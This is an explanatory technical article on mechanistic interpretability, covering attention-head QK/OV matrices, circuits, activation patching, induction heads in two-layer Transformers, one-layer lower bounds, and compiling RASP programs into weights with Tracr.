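# Induction heads, circuits in small Transformers, and whether trained models resemble compiled programs

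## Background: Transformers, circuits and what it would mean to contain a program

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks). Transformer language models predict the next token. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Training doesn't produce a description of the procedure the weights carry out, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that procedure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to a programmer turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

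Efforts to reverse-engineer trained Transformers have gone furthest in small models, where the best-known discovery is the induction head, a component that continues a repeated pattern. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language designed around the Transformer's operations, into Transformer weights. A compiled model contains a program by construction, but whether a trained model does is less clear and depends on what "contain" means.

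Whether trained models resemble compiled programs matters both for testing interpretability tools and for safety. Lindner and colleagues proposed testing tools on compiled models because the builders of these models know the right explanation in advance, but a tool's success there carries over to trained models only if the two kinds of model are alike in the relevant respects. On safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks a particular capability. Reading the model's algorithm could verify this only if the model has a readable algorithm.

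### The parts of a Transformer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer takes as input and adds to.

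Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. With $x_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and normalisation left out for now,

$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

The final residual stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A later layer can delete an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can speak of one component's contribution to the output.

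The MLP computes $\sigma(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A Transformer with no layers reduces to the product $W_EW_U$, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

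Layer normalisation keeps the input to each attention or MLP part in range. It subtracts the mean of the input vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

### One attention head, in two matrices

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs together. Write $x$ for the whole stream as a table with one row per position. The usual formula for a head has four weight matrices:

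$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x) = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O.$$

The rows of $xW_Q$, $xW_K$ and $xW_V$ are the queries, keys and values, each a vector of length $d_k$, often 64 or 128. The attention pattern $A$ contains the weight that each position gives to itself and to every other position. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design used in GPT-style language models, the weights on later positions are zero.

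The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues merged them. In Lindner and colleagues' notation, $W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ and $W_{OV} = W_VW_O$, which gives

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^\top), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x) = A\,x\,W_{OV}.$$

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them. The softmax is the head's only nonlinear step, so with the pattern $A$ held fixed, the output is a linear function of the stream.

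A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary two tokens, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), and ignore position. Let $W_{QK}$ have a single nonzero entry, a 3 in the row for *a* and the column for *b*, so that any position holding *a* gives a score of 3 to positions holding *b* and 0 to the rest. On the input *a b a*, the third position has scores 0, 3 and 0. Exponentiating gives 1, 20.1 and 1, and dividing by the total of 22.1 gives the last row of

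$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.045 & 0.909 & 0.045 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $W_{OV}$ is the identity matrix, the head's output at the third position, the final *a*, is about (0.09, 0.91), and the stream there becomes (1.09, 0.91). It now contains the information that a *b* came before this *a*. If the entry of 3 were 10 instead, more than 0.9999 of the weight would fall on *b*, which is close to the all-or-nothing selection expected of a program.

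### Circuits, interventions and superposition

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers who propose a circuit typically do not claim it is the smallest one that can carry out the behaviour.

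Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and the replacement can push the model's activations far from their normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors replacing the output with either its average over a set of inputs or its value on some other input. Both substitutions erase only information that varies across the inputs, so if every test sentence is in English, whatever the component contributes about English remains.

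Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal activation with its value on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by its saved value. The experimenter then checks whether the logits move from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the patched component handles the landmark.

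The result of patching depends on its direction. If an output needs both components A and B, copying a good value of A into a run on a corrupted prompt restores nothing, because B is still wrong, while copying a corrupted A into a good run breaks the behaviour. If either component alone is enough, the results reverse. Trained models have such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite backup heads that compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the original head, so a single ablation can make an important head look minor.

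Another difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since activating one feature looks like slightly activating its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have a lot of room for superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large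 language models as a hypothesis.

### Four ways to resemble a compiled model

A trained model could resemble a compiled one in its outputs, its algorithm, its intermediate variables or its weights.

Two models can give the same outputs on one set of inputs and different outputs on another. A compiled sorting model follows its program on any list up to the maximum length its compiler allowed for. A trained model may sort perfectly at the lengths in its training data but fail on longer lists. It then lacks length generalisation and matches the program only at some lengths.

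Two models can produce the same outputs using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and compare the result with the full sequence. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from that range with no duplicates must include each number once. From each program they generated 100 models with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then tested whether one model's internal activations were closer, up to a linear transformation, to those of its own variants than to those of another model. A score of 1 means the test could not distinguish the two models. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against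 the duplicate-finding programs, so the activations showed a difference between the two methods that was not visible in the outputs.

To test whether a network follows one particular algorithm, researchers usually use causal abstraction. They map some of the network's activations to a variable in the algorithm. They then run both the network and the algorithm on one input, replace the activations and the variable with their values from a second input, and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Definitions in this family vary in strictness, and *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that some allow the network to encode the information only latently.

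More than one algorithm can get a perfect score as an explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms against the network, and both passed, with 159 perfect mappings in total. Such a small task constrains a network very little, and training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But larger networks had more explanations, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The claim that a model contains a particular program is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless there is also a reason to reject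 the rival programs.

Models that share a broad algorithm can still differ in their intermediate variables. Two models might both check whether two lists are permutations of each other by sorting them, but if one sorts in ascending order and the other in descending order, their intermediate lists will differ. The same variable can also be encoded in several ways. A count of 3 might be a length along one direction, or a 1 in the fourth of several dimensions reserved for the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Tracr gives every variable in a compiled model its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, for the whole depth of the network. A trained model could compute the same count but store it in superposition with many other features, so a method that easily finds the count in one model might miss it in the other.

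### Why the weights cannot be compared entry by entry

The remaining possibility, that the weights are the same, makes no sense as a comparison of matrices number by number, because very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, catalogue the changes that leave a Transformer's outputs alone. The main ones are these:

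| Part of the model | Change to the weights | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reorder the columns of $W_1$ and entries of $b_1$, and the rows of $W_2$ to match | Any order |
| Heads in a layer | Exchange whole heads, each with its four matrices | Any order |
| Inside a QK matrix | $W_Q \to W_QM$ and $W_K \to W_K(M^{-1})^\top$ | Any invertible $M$ |
| Inside an OV matrix | $W_V \to W_VN$ and $W_O \to N^{-1}W_O$ | Any invertible $N$ |
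| Residual stream | Rotate the embedding and every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it | Normalisation gains folded into neighbouring weights |

A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent head orderings, not counting the continuous changes. Some designs have fewer symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary position encodings, which build position into the queries and keys, restrict the choice of $M$.

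Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework treats the residual stream as having no special axes, so that one can rotate it freely, but it leaves out layer normalisation. Layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so a rotation that mixes coordinates before this step generally gives a different result from the same rotation after it. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) showed how to remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the matrices that follow and the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that come before. The remaining normalisation only rescales each vector by its length, which a rotation does not change, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. They proved that, after these changes, any rotation of the stream applied consistently to all the weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

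Without the folding, far fewer coordinate changes preserve the model's function. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proved that layer normalisation normally allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together, while RMSNorm also allows flipping each sign separately. Coordinate 17 of one RMSNorm model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Across seven architectures, permitted changes moved the logits by at most 0.000128. Separate sign flips in GPT-2, which layer normalisation doesn't generally allow, moved them by 105.8.

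A fair comparison of weights therefore has to account for these symmetries. After doing so, Theus and colleagues could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in error. This does not show that the two models have the same weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that models trained from different random starting points, or seeds, have activations that match up to a rotation, but that the weights producing those activations do not match. If two training runs on the same task do not produce matching weights, there is little reason to expect a training run to match a compiler, which also builds models of unusual shape. Tracr's models, for example, have no layer normalisation, and its program for counting one token compiles to a stream of only 14 dimensions.

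Some products of weights stay the same under all the changes inside a head and every rotation of the stream. For a head in the first layer, the matrix $W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top$ gives the score between every pair of tokens, and $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ gives how attending to each token affects the logit of every token. The rows and columns of these matrices correspond to tokens, which have fixed meanings, unlike the axes of the stream. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but in principle one can read them directly.

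## The induction circuit as read from the weights of two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues started by training decoder-only Transformers with zero, one or two layers and no MLPs, so attention heads were the only components between the embedding and the unembedding. Most of these models had 12 heads per layer, with 64 dimensions per head, and took in up to 2,048 tokens. Because every head adds its output to the residual stream, the whole model can be multiplied out into a sum of terms, called the path expansion, in which each term follows a single path from the input tokens to the logits.

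### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Let $t$ be the input as a table with one row per position, where each row has a 1 in the column of its token and 0 elsewhere. Then $tW_E$ is the table of embeddings, and a model with no layers computes the logits

$$T_0 = t\,W_E W_U.$$

A zero-layer model can at best learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. The term that encodes these statistics also appears in every deeper model as the direct path, where it tends to cover pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

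With one layer, each head $h$ adds $A^h t W_E W_{OV}^h$ to the stream before the unembedding, which gives

$$T_1 = t\,W_E W_U + \sum_h A^h\, t\,\big(W_E W_{OV}^h W_U\big).$$

*RoVE* (2026) points out that this form also holds for rotary position encodings. The pattern $A^h$ then depends on the distance between tokens, while the OV matrix stays the same at every distance.

Each head's term involves three tokens: the current one, an earlier one that the head attends to, and the next one, whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and found examples by searching the two expanded matrices for large entries. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raised the probability of "nes", as in Knesset. Most heads mainly copied, raising the probability of the token they attended to. Some could copy a word even when its two occurrences were split into tokens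 differently. The tokenizer had a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

Reading the weights also explained some errors that Elhage and colleagues often saw in their one-layer models. A head's attention score depends on the earlier token and the current one, and its effect on the output depends on the earlier token and the next one, but no part of the head depends on all three together. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

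A list of skip-trigrams doesn't fully describe a one-layer model, because the softmax makes earlier tokens compete for attention. Suppose the first token is *p* or *q*, the second is *r* or *s*, and the third is always *z*. The correct next token is 1 after *prz* and *qsz*, and 0 after *psz* and *qrz*. A model can't solve this task if each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the preference for 1 over 0, because the two pairs of prompts contain the same tokens overall and so have the same total preference. Two attention heads can solve it. The first attends to *q* if it is present and adds nothing; otherwise it attends to the second token, favouring 1 for *r* and 0 for *s*. The second head attends to *p* if it is present and adds nothing; otherwise it attends to the second token, favouring 0 for *r* and 1 for *s*. Understanding one entry of a QK matrix therefore requires knowing which other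 tokens are likely to be in the prompt.

### What a second layer adds

Heads in the second layer take in a stream that already contains the output of the first. The expansion of the logits becomes

$$T_2 = t\,W_E W_U + \sum_{h} A^h t\,W_E W_{OV}^h W_U + \sum_{g,\,h} A^g A^h\, t\,W_E W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g W_U,$$

where the middle sum covers the heads of both layers, and the last sum covers every pair of a first-layer head $h$ and a second-layer head $g$. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two.

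The paths through two heads come from V-composition, in which the later head moves information that the earlier head has moved. The pair acts like one additional head with the attention pattern $A^gA^h$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together move information from two tokens back. To measure how much these pairs mattered, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns in a normal run. They then reran the model with those patterns fixed, limited how many heads a path could pass through, and compared the losses. Pairs of heads contributed little, and individual second-layer heads mattered most.

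But fixing the patterns hides the other effect of a second layer, which is that the first layer can change where later heads attend. Write $x = tW_E$, and leave out position, which these models add only when computing queries and keys. The scores of a second-layer head $g$ before the softmax are then

$$x W_{QK}^g x^\top + \sum_h \underbrace{A^h x\,W_{OV}^h W_{QK}^g\, x^\top}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \sum_h \underbrace{x\,W_{QK}^g (W_{OV}^h)^\top x^\top (A^h)^\top}_{\text{K-composition}} + \dots,$$

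where the dots stand for terms in which first-layer heads contribute to both sides. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, derive the same expansion in full. In Q-composition, an earlier head changes what the current position matches against. In K-composition, it changes what the attended positions offer for matching. Elhage and colleagues argue that composition makes a two-layer model more like a program running an algorithm than like the lookup tables of a one-layer model. Their main evidence is the induction head, which relies on K-composition.

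### The ideal induction circuit

Given A B … A, the circuit predicts B. Its simplest form needs one attention head in each layer and can also be written as a short RASP program. To describe it, we can split the residual stream at each position into two blocks, $(c, p)$, where $c$ holds the current token as a one-hot vector and $p$ starts empty.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, meaning that each position attends to the one just before it. The head's OV matrix copies the previous position's $c$ block into the current position's $p$ block. On the sequence A B C A, the stream at B then contains both "B" and the information that A came before it.

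The second-layer head is the induction head. Its QK matrix compares the $c$ block of the current position with the $p$ block of every position up to and including the current one. The final A matches the position whose predecessor was A, which is the position of B. The OV matrix then copies B's $c$ block to the output. With a match score of 8 and a copying strength of 10, both chosen for this example, the matrices are

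$$W_{OV}^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{QK}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&8I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}10I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second-layer head's attention from the final A is then as follows.

| Position | Token | Predecessor stored by layer 1 | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | A | 8 | 0.9990 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.0003 |
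| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.0003 |

The attention on B is $e^8/(e^8+3) = 2981/2984$. The head therefore adds 9.99 to the logit for B and less than 0.01 to each of the others. (The example leaves out the special start token at the front of each text in Elhage and colleagues' models. Without it, the first A would have only itself to attend to in layer 1.)

These numbers would be too small in a real model. In a context of 2,048 tokens, a score of 8 against 2,047 zeros gives B only 59% of the attention, while a score of 16 gives it more than 99.9%. A margin that works in a short context may therefore fail in a much longer one. A large vocabulary has a similar effect on the output. If 49,999 other tokens have logits near 0, a logit of 9.99 gives B a probability of only 30%, and reaching 98% takes a copying strength of about 15.

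The ideal circuit also doesn't determine which token to predict when A has occurred more than once before. On A B A C A, the head splits its attention almost equally between B and C. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the induction task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution. If the prediction has to be the token after the most recent earlier A, the second-layer head also needs some preference for nearby positions.

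Position is otherwise needed only in the first layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for the basic task, with the first layer using only relative position and the second using only token similarity. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes how the previous-token head's OV matrix maps the embedding of A to a new direction. This direction is nearly perpendicular to B's own embedding, so the two can share the residual stream without separate blocks, and the induction head can match one with little interference from the other.

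Other algorithms produce the same behaviour. If the residual stream contains position embeddings, a first-layer head can find the earlier A and copy its position to the current token, and a second-layer head can then attend to the position after it. This version uses Q-composition instead of K-composition. Elhage and colleagues' models couldn't use it because their residual streams contained no position embeddings, so the design ruled out this explanation before the analysis began.

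### Recognising the circuit in trained weights

To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for every pair. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^g (W_{OV}^h)^\top\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^g\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^h\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head computes its keys from the directions that the earlier head adds to. In the worked example it is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, and the matching scores for Q- and V-composition are exactly 0. From trained scores they subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shape.

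"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported that the only substantial composition in one two-layer model was K-composition between a single previous-token head and several second-layer heads. A later correction showed that the trained circuit was less tidy than the ideal one. Because of a bug, the software had computed a different matrix product, one that responds strongly to induction and filters out other kinds of composition. The correct formula still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also depended on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

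Yamagiwa and colleagues showed that, even when computed correctly, the composition score can be dominated by a few directions with large weights. It also changes substantially when the weights are simplified in ways that don't affect the model's outputs. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures only the overlap between the subspace that one head adds to and the subspace from which another takes its input. In a two-layer attention-only model, they compared the scores between the top two previous-token heads and the top two induction heads. The projection kernel was high only for the two pairs linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of these pairs, and was relatively larger for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLPs, the two measures ranked pairs of heads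 similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Since researchers look at the strongest pairs, a high composition score is better treated as a reason to investigate further than as proof of a circuit.

A high score shows only that two heads interact. For induction, the K-composition term must also match each token with itself, and the OV matrix must copy. Elhage and colleagues tested for both with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough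 for Elhage and colleagues to class those heads as copying.

For an induction head, the matching matrix is $W_E W_{QK}^g (W_{OV}^h)^\top W_E^\top$. In the worked example this equals $8I$, so all its eigenvalues are 8. In the trained two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads by their composition scores, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a large product of matrices can have eigenvalues of either sign.

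Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are each token's effect on its own logit, but individual tokens can still go the other way. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence and not as a definition of copying.

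On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Bigram statistics are useless on such text, and the model had seen nothing like it in training. When there was no earlier copy, the heads attended to the start token and did almost nothing. This is good evidence that they apply one general rule to many tokens, as a program would, rather than looking up familiar phrases. The evidence concerns only what the heads attend to, though. Later researchers tested the mechanism causally by removing or altering its parts.

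### Why one layer is not enough

A head in a single-layer model can't use the same method. Its attention score for B's position depends on B, that position and the current token, none of which indicates that A came just before B. In the two-layer circuit, the first layer combines information about A and B at B's position.

In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025) isolated this point with a lookup task. The input is a list of keys and values, followed by one key whose value the model must return. If each key shares a position with its value, one layer with one head and a 4-dimensional stream can solve the task for lists of any length, provided the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. If keys and values alternate, with the keys in arbitrary order, a one-layer model has to grow with the length of the list,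 but a small two-layer model still works.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a similar limit for induction. If a one-layer Transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ embedding dimensions and $p$ bits of precision solves the task on all sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$, even when the vocabulary has only three tokens. A two-layer Transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows as $\log n$, when the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens.

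The proof turns the Transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob has an index $i^*$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Only Alice may send a message, and since she doesn't know the index, she must send at least $k$ bits to guarantee that Bob can answer. Now consider the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_k\, f_k\; ?,$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The token after the earlier "?" is the bit Bob wants, so a model that solves the induction task outputs it at the final position.

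An attention head outputs a weighted average over positions, and both the numerator and the denominator of that average split into a sum over Alice's positions and a sum over Bob's. For each head, Alice only has to send the weighted average over her positions and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob combines these with his own positions and computes the model's answer. Alice's message is at most a constant times $hmp$ bits, but it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow with $n$. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer mixes Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second computes its attention.

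The theorem assumes that the model is right on every input and that rounding its internal numbers to $p$ bits never changes its answers. It places almost no limit on the rest of the model. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and any computation can follow the attention layer, so adding a large MLP there does not help. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) removed the precision assumption for two related tasks, but not for induction.

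The theorem describes how size must grow, and it does not rule out induction in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is 147,456. This is far more than the number of bits Alice has to send at a context of 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,000, or about 16,000 if each of her tokens comes from a vocabulary of 50,000. Part of the reason such models don't form induction heads must therefore lie in training. In a synthetic task by Bietti and colleagues, two-layer models correctly predicted over 99% of the tokens that could be determined only from context, against about 55% for one-layer models. On Strobl and colleagues' alternating lists of 20 keys and values, the best one-layer model reached 69.8% and the best two-layer model 100%. Researchers have run other experiments to study how training arrives at the two-layer solution.

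*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens, not just one.

### What the path expansion leaves out

MLPs make up about two-thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and the path expansion can't pass through them because their activation function is nonlinear. One can still expand a neuron's input into paths, and the last MLP's effect on the logits is linear in its neurons' activations. Heads that exchange information with MLPs are also only partly readable, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method covers less than a third of the parameters of an ordinary model.

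Their models had layer normalisation, which the formulas omit. The rescaling that remains after folding depends on the input, so the strength of a path varies between texts. Paths through different layers also go through different rescalings, which makes their importance hard to compare from the weights alone.

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer. Two layers of 12 heads give $13^2 = 169$ paths to the logits, but the 12 layers of GPT-2 small give $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs or the paths that affect attention scores. Elhage and colleagues reported that larger models also contain many induction heads built by K-composition with previous-token heads. But the induction circuit is a small part of those models, and at best it is the only part researchers can yet read from the weights.

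## Programs written by hand and compiled into weights

An algorithm gets harder to read from a model's weights with every added layer, but someone who writes the algorithm into the weights already knows what each weight is for. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP) for describing a Transformer's computation without writing out its matrices.

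### The RASP language

A RASP program turns an input sequence into an output sequence of the same length. Its variables, known as sequence operations or s-ops, hold one value per position. Every program starts from two s-ops, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions, counted from 0). On the input "hello", `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. S-ops correspond roughly to the contents of the residual stream.

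Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1` or `tokens == "x"`, compute a new value at each position from the values already at that position. They correspond to MLPs. RASP puts almost no restriction on these operations, since a large enough MLP can approximate nearly any function.

A RASP program moves information between positions with a `select` followed by an `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition. It returns a selector, a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. An entry is true if its query and key meet the condition. The selector corresponds to the attention pattern. `aggregate` takes the selector and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values at the selected positions. If a row has only one selected position, `aggregate` returns that value unchanged,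 so programs can also copy values that can't be averaged, such as letters and words. If a row has none, it returns a default value such as 0.

The following program, the main example in the Tracr paper, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x".

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1]. The selector allows each position to use itself and everything before it:

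$$\text{prevs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging `is_x` over the selected positions gives 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, so the output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

RASP leaves out anything a Transformer could not do. The number of times a program repeats a step can't depend on the input, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. The condition in `select` can only compare one key with one query, just as an attention score depends on one pair of positions.

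Weiss and colleagues modelled Transformers in which every position can attend to every other. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version of RASP for decoder-only models, which blocks attention to later positions and treats the last output as the prediction of the next token. In the original language, a program can find the input length $n$ by averaging a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, then taking the reciprocal of the result, $1/n$. Under causal attention, the same program instead returns the number of tokens so far.

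Weiss and colleagues could work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads would be enough to run it. Tracr added the step of producing the weights.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with a node for each operation in between.

In the second step, Tracr lists the values that each s-op could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance, though it can include values that never occur in practice. Tracr needs this list for categorical variables, which it stores as one-hot vectors, with one dimension for each possible value and a 1 in the current value's dimension. If the programmer marks a variable as numerical instead, Tracr stores its value as a number in a single dimension. Averages such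 as `frac_prevs` need the numerical form.

The third step translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head. An MLP for a categorical variable is a lookup table in which each input value activates its own neuron, whose output weights contain the answer. For `is_x`, the neuron for "x" adds 1 to the `is_x` dimension and the neurons for other tokens add nothing. A function of two categorical variables needs a neuron for every pair of values, so two variables with 1,000 values each need a million neurons. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$, for example, is active only if the dimensions $u$ and $v$ both contain a 1. For numerical variables, the MLP divides the inputs into small intervals and assigns an output to each.

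To build an attention head, Lindner and colleagues start with a matrix $\tilde W$ that has a 1 for every pair of query and key values that meets the condition, and 0 elsewhere. The QK matrix is then

$$W_{QK} = 100\left(\tilde W + \tfrac12\, e_{\text{one}}\, e_{\text{start}}^\top\right).$$

Here $e_{\text{one}}$ is the unit vector for a dimension that contains 1 at every position, and $e_{\text{start}}$ is the unit vector for the start token, a beginning-of-sequence token that Tracr puts in front of every input. Selected positions get a score of 100, the start token 50 and all other positions 0. At the "c" in "xacx", three positions have a score of 100, so each gets almost exactly a third of the attention, and the start token gets less than $10^{-22}$.

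When the condition selects no positions, nearly all the attention goes to the start token, and the head adds the default value. Without a start token, the scores would all be equal, and the head would average over all positions because softmax weights always add up to 1.

Counting also relies on the start token. RASP's `selector_width` counts the positions that a selector picks out in each row. To compile it, Tracr raises the start token's score to 100 and has the head copy only a marker from the start token. If the selector picks out $w$ positions, the head outputs $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP recovers $w$ by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. In "abac", for example, a selector for matching tokens picks out both copies of "a", so the start token gets a third of the attention at each "a", and the MLP turns 1/3 into 2.

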